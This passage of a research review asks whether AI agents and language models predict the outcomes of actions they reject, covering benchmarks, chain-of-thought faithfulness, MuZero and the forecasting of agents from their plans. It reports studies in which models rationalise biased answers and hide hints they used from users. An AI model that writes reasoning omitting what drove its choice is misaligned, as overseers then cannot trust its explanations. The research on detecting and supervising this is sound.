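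Suppose 20 fields in the town change over the next 48 time units, and the model's choice affects only two of them. A model that correctly predicts only those two changes scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 20) = 0.18 on look-ahead. If those two fields are the only differences between the worlds, the same knowledge is enough for a counterfactual score of 1.

The model also answers the counterfactual question after seeing what actually happened, and the question is about its latest action, so errors have had less time to build up. Sometimes it can copy the answer from the state before that action. For example, if it opened a gate and the alternative was to wait, the gate would still be closed. The counterfactual scores therefore don't show that these models are better at hindsight than at planning.

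The alternatives are legal actions that the program finds, so the test is more relevant to rejected actions than a record of what agents did. But the model may not have come close to choosing these alternatives, and the scores don't separate plausible ones from absurd ones.

The results also don't establish what the best systems can do. Four of the eight models were small, cheap "Flash" versions, and the test included no Claude models and left out the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. Chen and colleagues treat the results for Kimi K3 and Qwen-3.8-Max as preliminary because each comes from a single round of runs. Some models also played different variants of the six cases. GLM 5.3 did much worse than its own Flash version, even when it was given the rules, so something other than knowledge of the world may have lowered its score.

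### Forecasting machine-learning experiments

Agents that do machine-learning research write, run and revise programs, and each run can take hours. Predicting the results well would save much of that time. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two solutions would do better. Given a verified analysis of the data, the models were right in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%.

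Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a model to predict what a program will print, including any error message and the program's score on validation data. The model is given the program, the available software packages, a description of the data and the time limit. The researchers started with a language model of only four billion parameters and trained it on 497,056 runs from coding agents working on 17 machine-learning competitions. More than half of these runs crashed, so the training data included many failures.

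They tested the model on 1,700 new programs for the same competitions. A predicted score counted as correct if it was within 5% of the real one.

| Method | Printed output | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no extra training | 41.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, no extra training | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| Copy the record of the most similar program | 28.0% | 55.6% |
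| Use typical results for the competition | – | 55.2% |

Remembering past scores from the same competition explains much of MLE-World's accuracy on validation scores. A method that ignores the program and gives the competition's median score at that stage is right 55.2% of the time. The prompted models had no access to those scores, so MLE-World's lead over them partly reflects familiarity with the competitions. Its lead over the median is better evidence that it predicts what a particular program will do. Its lead on printed output is also better evidence, because a one-line difference between programs can cause a different error, so copying from a similar program rarely works.

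On three competitions that Ko and colleagues left out of training, MLE-World predicted 53.3% of outputs correctly, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek and 21.1% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Its lead over DeepSeek was 11 points, down from 37 on the competitions it was trained on, so much of its advantage was specific to those competitions. Both prompted models are also far from the strongest available, and a stronger one might have done well without training on these records.

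The program describes in detail what will happen, so a careful reader could work out many of the answers. MLE-World identified every syntax error in the test, since these are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, predicting only 46% of their outputs correctly, because running time depends on quantities it has to estimate.

MLE-World's predictions were right more often when its confidence was higher. Forecasts of laboratory experiments have been less reliable. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers experiments in the natural sciences, models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their confidence. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. Models may forecast laboratory experiments less reliably partly because chemistry experiments don't leave hundreds of thousands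 of complete logs, as computer programs do.

### Do the forecasts improve the search?

Ko and colleagues then gave MLE-World's predictions to a coding agent. At each step, the agent wrote several candidate programs, compared their predicted results and ran only one. After 12 hours, the agent's solutions ranked on average at the 45.4th percentile of the competition leaderboards without predictions. With predictions, the average was between 47.1 and 52.1, depending on how the agent used them. Only the largest gain, 6.7 points with a standard error of 2.5, is clearly distinguishable from chance.

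In a more controlled comparison, agents started from the same 150 points in a search, with and without the predicted output. With three ways of using the predictions, the average percentile rose from 13.0 to 15.4, from 10.4 to 15.3 and from 14.0 to 20.6. The predictions can therefore improve decisions about programs that nobody has run.

The best method in the main experiment favoured candidates with uncertain results. In a separate test, adding this preference raised the average percentile from 38.6 to 45.4. As with the untried $10 option, an agent that always runs the program with the best forecast may never discover that it underestimated another one.

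Accepting confident predictions and running programs mainly when confidence was low also cut the agent's time on real runs by 30–40%, with similar results. The agent still ran any program predicted to set a new best score, so a wrong prediction could waste time or make it miss a good program, but could not by itself decide the final submission.

These gains all come from competitions that MLE-World had trained on, and the agent without predictions had no access to the half million earlier runs. Ko and colleagues didn't test an agent that could look up those runs directly, so some of the benefit may come from access to the records rather than from the predictions.

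## Do written reasoning steps do the predicting?

A language model can describe the result of an action before choosing whether to take it. If its choice depends on that description, the prediction is in the text, where anyone can read it. But a model can also write a plausible prediction for a choice it would have made anyway.

### Simulating the options in text

In the simplest version, the model writes down one option and its expected result, does the same for the next option, then reads both results and compares them. Suppose a boat has 12 litres of fuel. The eastern route has three legs that use 5, 4 and 2 litres, and the northern route uses 10 litres and takes twice as long. The model writes that going east would leave 7 litres after the first leg, 3 after the second and 1 on arrival. It writes that going north would leave 2 litres but take twice as long, and it chooses east.

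Writing down its reasoning gives the model more computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in a row before it has to produce a word. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* showed these steps inside Claude Opus 4.5 as it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass. The researchers used a "Jacobian lens", which lists the words that a layer's activations make the model more likely to write, immediately or later. The lens showed 21 first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. A long enough calculation would need more layers than the model has. But if the model writes "21", its next pass can start from that number with every layer available again.

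The text also serves as memory. In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers removed the ten most active of these word-like representations at each position, across a range of layers. This harmed the model's answers to school maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

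Written memory also preserves mistakes. Suppose the model writes that the first eastern leg leaves 5 litres instead of 7. It correctly subtracts 4 and gets 1, which isn't enough for the last leg, so it predicts that the boat would run out of fuel going east. It goes north instead and arrives safely. The northern trip doesn't reveal the mistake, just as the greedy agent never learned what the $10 option paid.

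This forecast was wrong, but the choice depended on it. A model can also write an accurate forecast that has no effect on its choice.

### Changing the forecast

A researcher can test whether a choice depends on a written forecast by changing the forecast and seeing whether the choice changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) gives a formal version of this test. The researcher replaces one reasoning step with a step that contradicts it, lets the model rewrite everything after that point, and compares the new answer with the old one. For the boat, she would replace "1 litre left on arrival" with "runs out of fuel on the last leg" and see whether the model now goes north.

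If editing the written reasoning changes the model's choice, that could be because the edit damaged the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that has to decide whether to intervene. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so the effect of the cut alone doesn't show how much the decisions depended on what the reasoning said. The fair comparison is between the filler and the real text. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with all of it, so the content had some influence, though less than the simple cut suggested.

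An unchanged choice after a step is deleted can also mislead, because the model may fill the gap by writing the step again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore generate many continuations from the same point. They count how many attempts it takes to remove a sentence's content, and measure the sentence's effect on the answer only when that content is completely absent.

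Several experiments have found that models' choices follow their written reasoning. In the grid task described earlier, where an inserted sentence could switch a model's preferred action, the researchers also copied the beginning of the model's reasoning from one decision into another. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that when the model then had to choose immediately, its action followed the copied reasoning. The edits they tried on its hidden activations gave much less control over the action.

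Following written reasoning can also lead a model to the worse action. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested this with 400 choices between two actions in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, by inserting a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model chose that action 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% after training on evaluating actions. The trained model's own reasoning still helped, since its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% without it.

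A model that ignores an inserted forecast may have decided in advance, or may have checked the forecast against the information available to it and rejected it. Researchers can't tell these apart with the editing test unless they also vary how easy the false forecast is to detect.

### Reasons the text leaves out

Models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, for example by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models frequently wrote explanations that rationalised the wrong answer, according to *What's the plan?* (2026).

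A 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added a hint that pointed to a particular answer and checked how often models that used the hint acknowledged it in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives the study's rate for DeepSeek R1 as 39%.

*Lie to Me* reports a much higher overall rate for the reasoning models it covers, but the figure depends on how the reasoning was graded. A Claude Sonnet model put the rate at 69.7%, while an automated pipeline that combined text patterns with another language model put it at 82.6%. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two differed by 43 percentage points. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the rise from 39% isn't good evidence that models have become more open. The paper also found that several models acknowledged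 hints in their reasoning but almost never in their answers to the user.

*What's the plan?* argues that a model that rationalises a suggested answer must already be considering that answer before it writes the explanation. This may often be true, but a suggestion can also influence the model more gradually. Macar and colleagues found that a hint the model never mentions subtly affects its reasoning, and that this effect builds up as the text gets longer and persists even if they remove the hint partway through. In such cases, the reasoning helps produce the answer, although it omits one of the causes.

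A forecast can therefore affect a model's choice without being grounded. Suppose the boat's owner mentions that she would enjoy the eastern route, and the model then writes that the northern route uses 14 litres and would leave the boat stranded. If a researcher corrected that figure, the model might well choose differently, so its choice depends on the forecast. But the forecast came from the owner's remark, not from anything the model had learned about the river. It would meet only the third of the three conditions for a grounded prediction, that the agent uses it.

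In the grid task, the researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose an action. The probability of the action it eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text explicitly announced a decision, the preference had usually settled well before, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). A forecast written after the preference settled probably made no difference to the choice. However, the preferred action changed six times on average before settling, so the earlier text may have mattered a great deal.

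In three cases from the same experiment, the model made an accurate prediction but did not use it. It walked into a wall even though it had correctly said, in answer to a separate question, that the way was blocked.

A model's later account of its method can be wrong as well. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it had got 95. It described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Inside the network, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5. This example is less relevant to whether written reasoning steps do the predicting, because the model wrote its explanation after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to it.

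### When the model can't skip the steps

One reply to these findings is that the hint experiments mostly use questions a model can answer without reasoning. Copying a hinted answer takes very little computation, so the text need not describe how the model reached its answer. If a task needs more steps than a single pass allows, the model has to write out the intermediate results to get the answer right.

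In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested two small models on a task of this kind. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file and leave the locked ones alone. At the start, it sees which files are locked. Occasionally, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The full history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out which files are locked by tracking the flips.

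When Qwen3-8B wrote no reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was 1.4–2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to 3.4–4.8%. Replacing the reasoning with dots of the same length or with reasoning from another episode didn't produce this benefit. An accurate table of the current locks was no substitute for the model's own reasoning either.

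The researchers also swapped reasoning between histories that differed in a single lock. The agent acted on the reasoning it received, even when that reasoning contradicted its own history. Its choice therefore depended on how the written reasoning described the lock.

Old reasoning is less useful, because events can make it wrong. In 75 test cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then a flip locked it. When the agent had to act without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its old notes and in 10 with them deleted. With both fresh reasoning and its old notes, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file had also been flipped earlier, and the fresh reasoning wrongly concluded that it was unlocked. As in the boat's fuel mistake, a wrong state in the text led to a wrong action. When the researchers ran both versions again, numbering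 the announcements in order cut such errors from 26 to 13.

These results support the reply, with some caveats. Written reasoning wasn't strictly necessary, since more than three-quarters of the attempts were legal without it. A larger model could presumably track more flips in a single pass, so it may not need to write out its steps on a task where a small model must. Even when a model does need to write out its steps, the text may omit something that influenced its choice.

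The reasoning in this task also concerns the present. Once the agent has worked out that a file is locked, the rules in its prompt already forbid moving it. A swap that changes the written lock status therefore changes both the state and its consequence. Such a swap gives good evidence that written states guide actions, but only indirect evidence about written forecasts.

### Plans inside a single pass

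If a model can settle on an action before the text announces it, it may also be looking ahead in its activations. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example in poetry. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. (A feature here is a pattern of activity that stands for a recognisable concept.)

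When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line in 25 other poems, and the model ended its next line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their tools missed such features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

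Showing that a model plans a future word requires an intervention, because a probe that reads the word from the activations isn't enough. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later outputs, but the model wouldn't need to plan any of them. The paper's stricter definition requires an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to write a context in which that word fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test, in which weakening the representation of a future word must change the words leading up to it.

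Some models meet this standard in simple cases. According to *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, a representation of "accountant" can cause a model to write "an" instead of "a" before that word. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

None of this requires the model to predict what an action would do. "Rabbit" is a word the model is going to write, so its feature represents a planned output. A predicted consequence would be, for example, "if I end with 'habit', the line won't make sense", or "if I tell her this, she'll be angry". The couplet comes fairly close to this, because the model has two candidates active and uses one. But the experiments show only that each candidate can shape the line, not that the model works out how both lines would turn out and picks the better one.

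One test in the Jacobian lens study looks more like choosing between actions. The model read a record of choices between A and B that ended with A, along with a statement that the last outcome made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with a single letter. Before the model answered, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these representations, the model's choice reversed in both versions.

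The model's activations contained a strategy, and its choice depended on that strategy. But only the strategy it had selected was strongly present, and a model could learn a strategy such as "if happy, repeat" without representing what A or B would lead to next. As with the Sokoban agent, the missing test is to change the model's prediction for one option and see whether its choice changes.

### Agents that can consult a simulator

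If agents' only problem were bad predictions, a perfect simulator should make them do much better. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested this with nine models that can process images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through rooms, move objects with a robot arm, and play Sokoban. Before each move, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment and see the result.

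| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | Over 99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
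| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average when they had the simulator, and none improved by more than two points. Some gains on single tasks were larger. GPT-5 went from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Instructing the agents to simulate before every move lowered success further.

Qian and colleagues attribute this to how the agents used the forecasts. Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others misread the results or ignored them and kept their original guess. In the rest of the study, which used image questions, agents tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it instead of comparing several. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the cases into these categories, so the exact shares are uncertain.

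The published procedure counts each simulated action towards the step limit, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real moves left. This may also explain some of the poor results, rather than a failure to use what the agent saw in simulation. The models are also old, and the study included no Claude or Gemini models, so a current agent might do much better.

Still, the coding agent in the previous section gained from far less reliable forecasts. Its procedure required it to compare predicted results, while Qian and colleagues let the agents decide when to ask for a forecast and how to use it.

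### Training an agent to act on what it states

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that an agent's statements affect its behaviour. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) tried to train for this effect directly. They called a statement correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour is consistent with it, and causally faithful if changing the statement changes the behaviour to match.

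The agent moved around five rooms in a 3D simulation. Each of the four outer rooms held a duck with a nonsense name, such as "dax" or "kleeg", and the agent had to find the one named in its instructions. The ducks usually kept their names from one search to the next, so remembering where each one was helped the agent. A separate output, trained on the true locations, gave each duck's room according to the agent's memory.

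These statements matched where the agent went next, but changing them couldn't affect its behaviour because no part of the agent took them as input. Feeding each statement back into the agent barely helped. The agent's memory already contained the same information, so learning to use the statement had no benefit.

Causal Self-Talk gives the agent a reason to use its statements by resetting its memory. At random moments in training, the researchers returned the memory to its state at the start of the episode but let the agent receive the latest statement. The agent could then find the right duck quickly only by using that statement. The researchers tried three training signals after a reset: the reward the agent went on to receive, how closely its behaviour matched what it would have done with its memory intact, and how well it could reconstruct the lost memory.

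The researchers inserted a statement that the duck was in a randomly chosen room and recorded whether the agent went there. When the statements gave all four ducks' locations in a simple code, all three training methods made the agent far more likely to follow them. With sentences such as "The dax is in the red room", training on reward worked best, matching behaviour worked moderately well, and reconstructing memory gave little or no benefit. Inserting true statements also helped the agent collect more reward when the ducks' names changed before every search.

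The result helps explain why reasoning matters more in some tasks than in others. An agent learns to rely on a message when the message contains something it can't easily get elsewhere, such as the erased memory in Causal Self-Talk or, in the file task, the outcome of a calculation that is hard to do in a single pass. When a model can already answer without its reasoning, as in many of the hint experiments, it has less need to use what it wrote.

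The agent was stating where the ducks were, not what its actions would do. Roy and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to goals, plans and an agent's model of the world, given the right training data. For forecasts, those data would have to include the results of options the agent turned down. They would also have to be accurate, because an agent trained to follow its own statements will follow false ones too. In the test with randomly chosen rooms, going to the wrong room counted as a success.

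## How should the answer change the way agents are built?

Developers have to decide how an agent will predict the results of actions it hasn't taken. They can rely on what the policy network learns by default, or also train it to predict what its actions will do. They can build a separate world model for the agent to search before it acts, or let the agent try the alternatives in a test environment.

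| Design | What supplies the prediction | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | Whatever the network picked up while learning to act | Training never checks its predictions for rejected actions |
| Policy also trained to predict outcomes | The same network, which learns what followed each action it took | The prediction can be accurate and still not affect the choice |
| Separate world model with search | A learned model that the agent runs forward for each candidate | Errors build up, and the search favours actions that the model overrates |
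| Trials in a test environment | The environment itself, or a copy of it | Someone must be able to copy or reset the environment, and every trial has a cost |

A policy alone takes the least compute to run, but its developers can't rely on it to predict what the actions it rejects would do. In the Sokoban and chess experiments, the rejected options that researchers found in the activations were mostly ones the network had come close to choosing. Developers can also combine a policy with a world model. As Zhu points out, a world model can help an agent plan when it acts, or supply simulated experience for training a policy that then acts without the world model.

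### One decision with a separate model

The best-known agent that searches a learned model is DeepMind's MuZero. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules. A boat that worked the same way would choose a heading as follows:

1. *Encode.* One network turns the recent observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
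2. *Roll out.* A second network takes the hidden state and a candidate heading, and outputs a predicted reward and a new hidden state. It then does the same for the next action in the sequence.
3. *Score.* A third network estimates the value of the last hidden state, and the agent adds this to the predicted rewards.
4. *Choose.* The agent takes the first action of the most promising sequence, observes what really happens, and starts again.

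Suppose each leg costs 1 in fuel, later rewards count for 90% as much at each step, and the agent looks two legs ahead. If the value network gives 10 for the position reached by going east and 5 for the one reached by going north, the scores are

east: −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2

north: −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 5 = 2.15.

The boat goes east, but it has also predicted what would happen if it went north, and a different prediction could have changed its choice. This design therefore largely passes one of the three tests for a grounded prediction, because the agent is built to use its predictions, though they may still be wrong.

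MuZero can't score every sequence of actions, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible sequences and mostly explores the promising branches. It ran 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari, and favoured the action the search visited most often.

### Errors that grow, and a search that finds them

In a rollout, each prediction is the input for the next one, so errors can build up. Suppose a boat's model adds a new error of 1 m at every step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by 20% because the model applies the current from the wrong place on the river. The predicted position is then off by 1 m after one step, 7.4 m after five and 26 m after ten. The boat can correct its position after each real move, but it has already used the ten-step prediction to choose that move. Shorter rollouts reduce this problem but rely more on the value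 network.

Searching makes the model's errors matter more. With four actions and five steps, there are 1,024 sequences. If the model greatly overrates 1% of them, a sequence picked at random will probably not be one of them, but a thorough search will find about ten and likely choose one. The same effect misleads an agent in offline learning when it picks the highest of many uncertain values.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a deliberately small world model on Sokoban. The model made such an error when it predicted that the player could push a box through a wall. An agent searching with this model could find a plan that looks excellent in the model but is impossible in the actual game.

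MuZero's results suggest that model errors limit how much searching helps. In Go, MuZero matched an agent that searched with the exact rules, even when both had about 100 times as much search time as MuZero had in training. In Atari, more searching helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate in Atari.

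### What MuZero's model is right about

MuZero's training compares each rollout with what happened in a real episode, and minimises

Σ_k (reward error + value error + policy error),

where k counts the steps of the rollout. (There is also a small penalty on large weights.) The policy error measures how far the predicted choice of action is from the one that the search recommended. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes, the transitions have no target of their own. Nothing requires the hidden state to match the real state of the environment.

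This saves the network from predicting every pixel of a video game, most of which don't matter. The theory behind it is called value equivalence. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the right values for those policies, even if it gets other things wrong. A fairly small model may be enough for a few policies, but it can give the wrong values for others.

For example, suppose a boat can sail to a harbour or a bay. It always drops anchor when it arrives, which earns a reward of 3 in either place. In the harbour it could earn 10 by unloading its cargo instead, but it has never tried. MuZero's training would allow the model to use the same hidden state for both places, because the boat's rewards, values and actions are the same in each. The model's predictions would be perfect for a boat that anchors, but it would have no basis for predicting that unloading works in the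 harbour and not in the bay.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, all without randomness. The paper compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The model became less accurate as the evaluated policy differed more from the one that had collected the data. The paper concluded that the model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate other policies, which limits how far planning can improve on what the agent already does.

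MuZero performs well despite this partly because its search rarely strays far from its policy. At each point in the tree, the search picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c × π × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action),

where Q is the action's estimated value, π is the probability that the policy network gives it, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has made 49 visits, including 24 to an action with π = 0.5. The second term is then about 0.18 for that action and 0.09 for an unvisited action with π = 0.01. So the search still favours the familiar action unless the other one has a clearly higher Q.

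He and colleagues found that this steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. This protects the agent from many of the model's mistakes, but the agent also makes little use of the model for actions its policy would reject. The researchers speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the policy and value networks better representations. They also cite an earlier study in which searching at decision time added little in most domains. In their own tests, search still performed substantially better than the policy network, though some of this improvement may be due to the value network.

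Losses like MuZero's have another weakness when the model represents chance. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that they favour models with little variation, even if these give the wrong value. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 10, so it is worth 5 on average. A model that correctly samples each state half the time will often sample the one that didn't occur, and its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 4, has an average squared error of 26. Training would therefore favour the second model, although it is wrong about both the outcome and the average. The paper proposes a corrected loss, and its experiments suggest that the correction matters for learning well with models that represent chance.

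### Training language agents on what their actions produce

The simplest addition to a language agent is to train its policy to predict the next observation as well as choose the next action. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* describes three methods that do this during reinforcement learning: ECHO, PaW and DGS-WM. With these methods, the network learns something from every step, even in an episode that fails.

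But an agent can accurately predict the next observation without knowing whether that observation is good for its task. Opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug may produce one short sentence that the whole task depends on. These methods also learn only from actions the agent took.

The paper's own method, WM-PPO, uses a separate world model but only during training. It builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which a network called the critic estimates the chance of success from the agent's current situation. At each step:

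1. The policy proposes four actions, and the agent carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts what the agent would observe after each different action.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success after each predicted observation.
4. Training makes the action with the best estimate more likely and the others less likely.

The critic's estimates are often unreliable, so the agent also replays part of each training episode and takes a different action at a random point. The real outcomes of these replays determine how much weight the comparisons get.

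In a preliminary test on ALFWorld's household tasks, the researchers kept the policy fixed and changed only how the agent picked one of its four proposals. It succeeded in 56.9% of games when it took the most common proposal, 66.4% when it compared predicted results, and 70.4% when it compared real results from a copy of the game. So learned predictions gave about 70% of the benefit of real ones. They were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. (For this test, the world model had also trained on actions that the policy didn't choose.)

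The main experiments also used ScienceWorld, a harder set of elementary science tasks. These are the success rates after training, when every agent acted without a world model:

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with about 40% more experience | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| PPO with outcome prediction (PaW) | 85.4% | 35.6% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |
| WM-PPO, comparisons train only the policy | 88.4% | 47.2% |
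| The same, with a world model that stops learning | 76.3% | 38.7% |

Outcome prediction helped as much as almost anything else on ALFWorld but not at all on ScienceWorld. PaW had only one training run in each environment, so its exact scores are uncertain. But the difference makes sense, because many ScienceWorld tasks depend on whether an action makes success impossible later, and the next observation may not show that.

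In one task, for example, the agent has to "focus" on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. The agent can focus on air, but air can't be moved into the box. The critics' estimated chance of success was 0.54–0.80 for a predicted move into the hallway, but only 0.03–0.34 for a predicted focus on air. When the researchers tried both actions, the agent failed in all 24 episodes after focusing on air and succeeded in 19 of 24 after going into the hallway. This is fairly good evidence that the agent correctly predicted an action's longer-term result. Late in training on ScienceWorld, when the estimates for two actions were far apart and their real outcomes differed, the preferred action was the better one 84% of the time. When the estimates were closer, the preference was little better than chance.

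The world model also had to keep learning, because as the policy improved, it reached situations and proposed actions that its early behaviour didn't cover. Late in training, on the comparisons with the widest gaps, the preferences of a world model trained only on early behaviour were right 53–64% of the time, compared with 88–93% for one that kept learning.

WM-PPO took 1.3–1.6 times as long to train as PPO and used 2.7–3.8 times as many GPU-hours. The evidence comes from one model with four billion parameters and two text environments that the researchers could replay exactly.

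The finished agent acts without the world model, relying on habits it learned from the model's predictions during training. It therefore needs little computation to run, but nobody can inspect the prediction behind a particular choice, and the agent can't consult the model in an unfamiliar situation. Two other language agents that the paper discusses, WMA and WebDreamer, keep a world model and use extra computation to compare predicted results before each action.

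### Running the alternatives

Software agents can sometimes run an alternative action instead of predicting what it would do. In *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026), the agent does this after an action fails. It proposes up to four small edits to the action, and a test suite, proof checker or similar program tries each one from a copy of the original state. If an edit works better, the agent can store both versions, their results and the conditions under which the edit applies.

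Suppose someone asks a database agent for people aged at least 18, and it searches for "age > 18". The agent tests "age >= 18" on the same database and finds that this gives the right answer. It can then store the correction for later requests that say "at least". A separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, decides whether to use a stored correction on a new task.

A trial in an exact copy answers an individual counterfactual. Pu and colleagues call the checking program a world model, but it runs the real test instead of approximating the test's result.

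With the language model gpt-oss-120b, the method raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 12 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. In a comparison on four types of task with two language models, it also used 7.7–42.0% fewer tokens on the tasks themselves. That saving excludes the computation used to train the network that selects corrections. Some of the comparison figures look odd. For example, generating extra candidate answers lowered scores on programming tasks with both models, so that baseline may have been weak.

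The trials show only what would have happened in the original task, so the agent still has to judge whether a new task is similar enough for the correction to apply. If the next request is for people "strictly above 18", the stored correction introduces an error. Pu and colleagues report that applying verified corrections to cases they don't fit can reverse the gains.

The agent also runs alternatives only after a failure, so an agent that counts its $5 as a success would never test the $10 option this way. And the method needs a state that someone can copy, which rules out trying three different emails on the same customer.

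### Forecasting an agent from its plans

An agent with a separate world model may also be easier to supervise, because its rollouts show what it is considering. Chung and colleagues tested this in Sokoban with four kinds of agent. MuZero and Thinker search a learned model, and Thinker also learns how to search. DRC has no separate model but behaves as if it plans, and Bush and colleagues later found representations of routes for the boxes inside it. IMPALA is an ordinary model-free agent.

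For each agent, the researchers trained another network to forecast the next five actions, and counted a forecast as correct only if it got all five right. With 50,000 steps of training data, forecasts for MuZero were correct 40% of the time when the forecaster received only the current state and action, and 87% when it also received the rollout that MuZero's search had visited most. Thinker's plans improved forecasts by a similar amount. The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved them only moderately.

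The forecasters also had to predict whether the agent would step on a particular blue square within five steps. Plans helped here too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't. The blue square had no effect on the reward, so these agents may not have represented it. A supervisor might face the same problem predicting a harm that the reward function leaves out.

MuZero's plans contained the blue square only because Chung and colleagues had trained its world model to predict the whole board. The original MuZero's hidden states needn't correspond to anything a person could recognise, so a developer who wants readable plans has to train for them. In this experiment, the extra training didn't make the agent any worse at Sokoban.

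Another approach is to train a world model just for the supervisor and run the agent inside it. This worked better than reading plans when the model was accurate. The researchers then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the network, cancelling 25% of the agent's actions at random, and showing the player slightly out of place. For forecasting actions, plans were generally more robust than simulations, because an agent still tends to follow a plan based on a false prediction, while an agent in a faulty simulation sees strange situations and may behave unusually. For forecasting the event, plans were better in some cases and simulations in others.

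These forecasts are all on-policy predictions, because they concern what the agent will do. A supervisor could use them to stop an agent before it misbehaves, though a false alarm would stop one that was going to behave well.

### Checking a plan against the agent's own model

A supervisor may also want to know what the agent expects its plan to cause. If the agent has a separate model with readable predictions, she can read the rollout. If it doesn't, the extraction theorem suggests that she could recover a transition function from the agent's choices under many different goals, then use it to predict what the plan would do.

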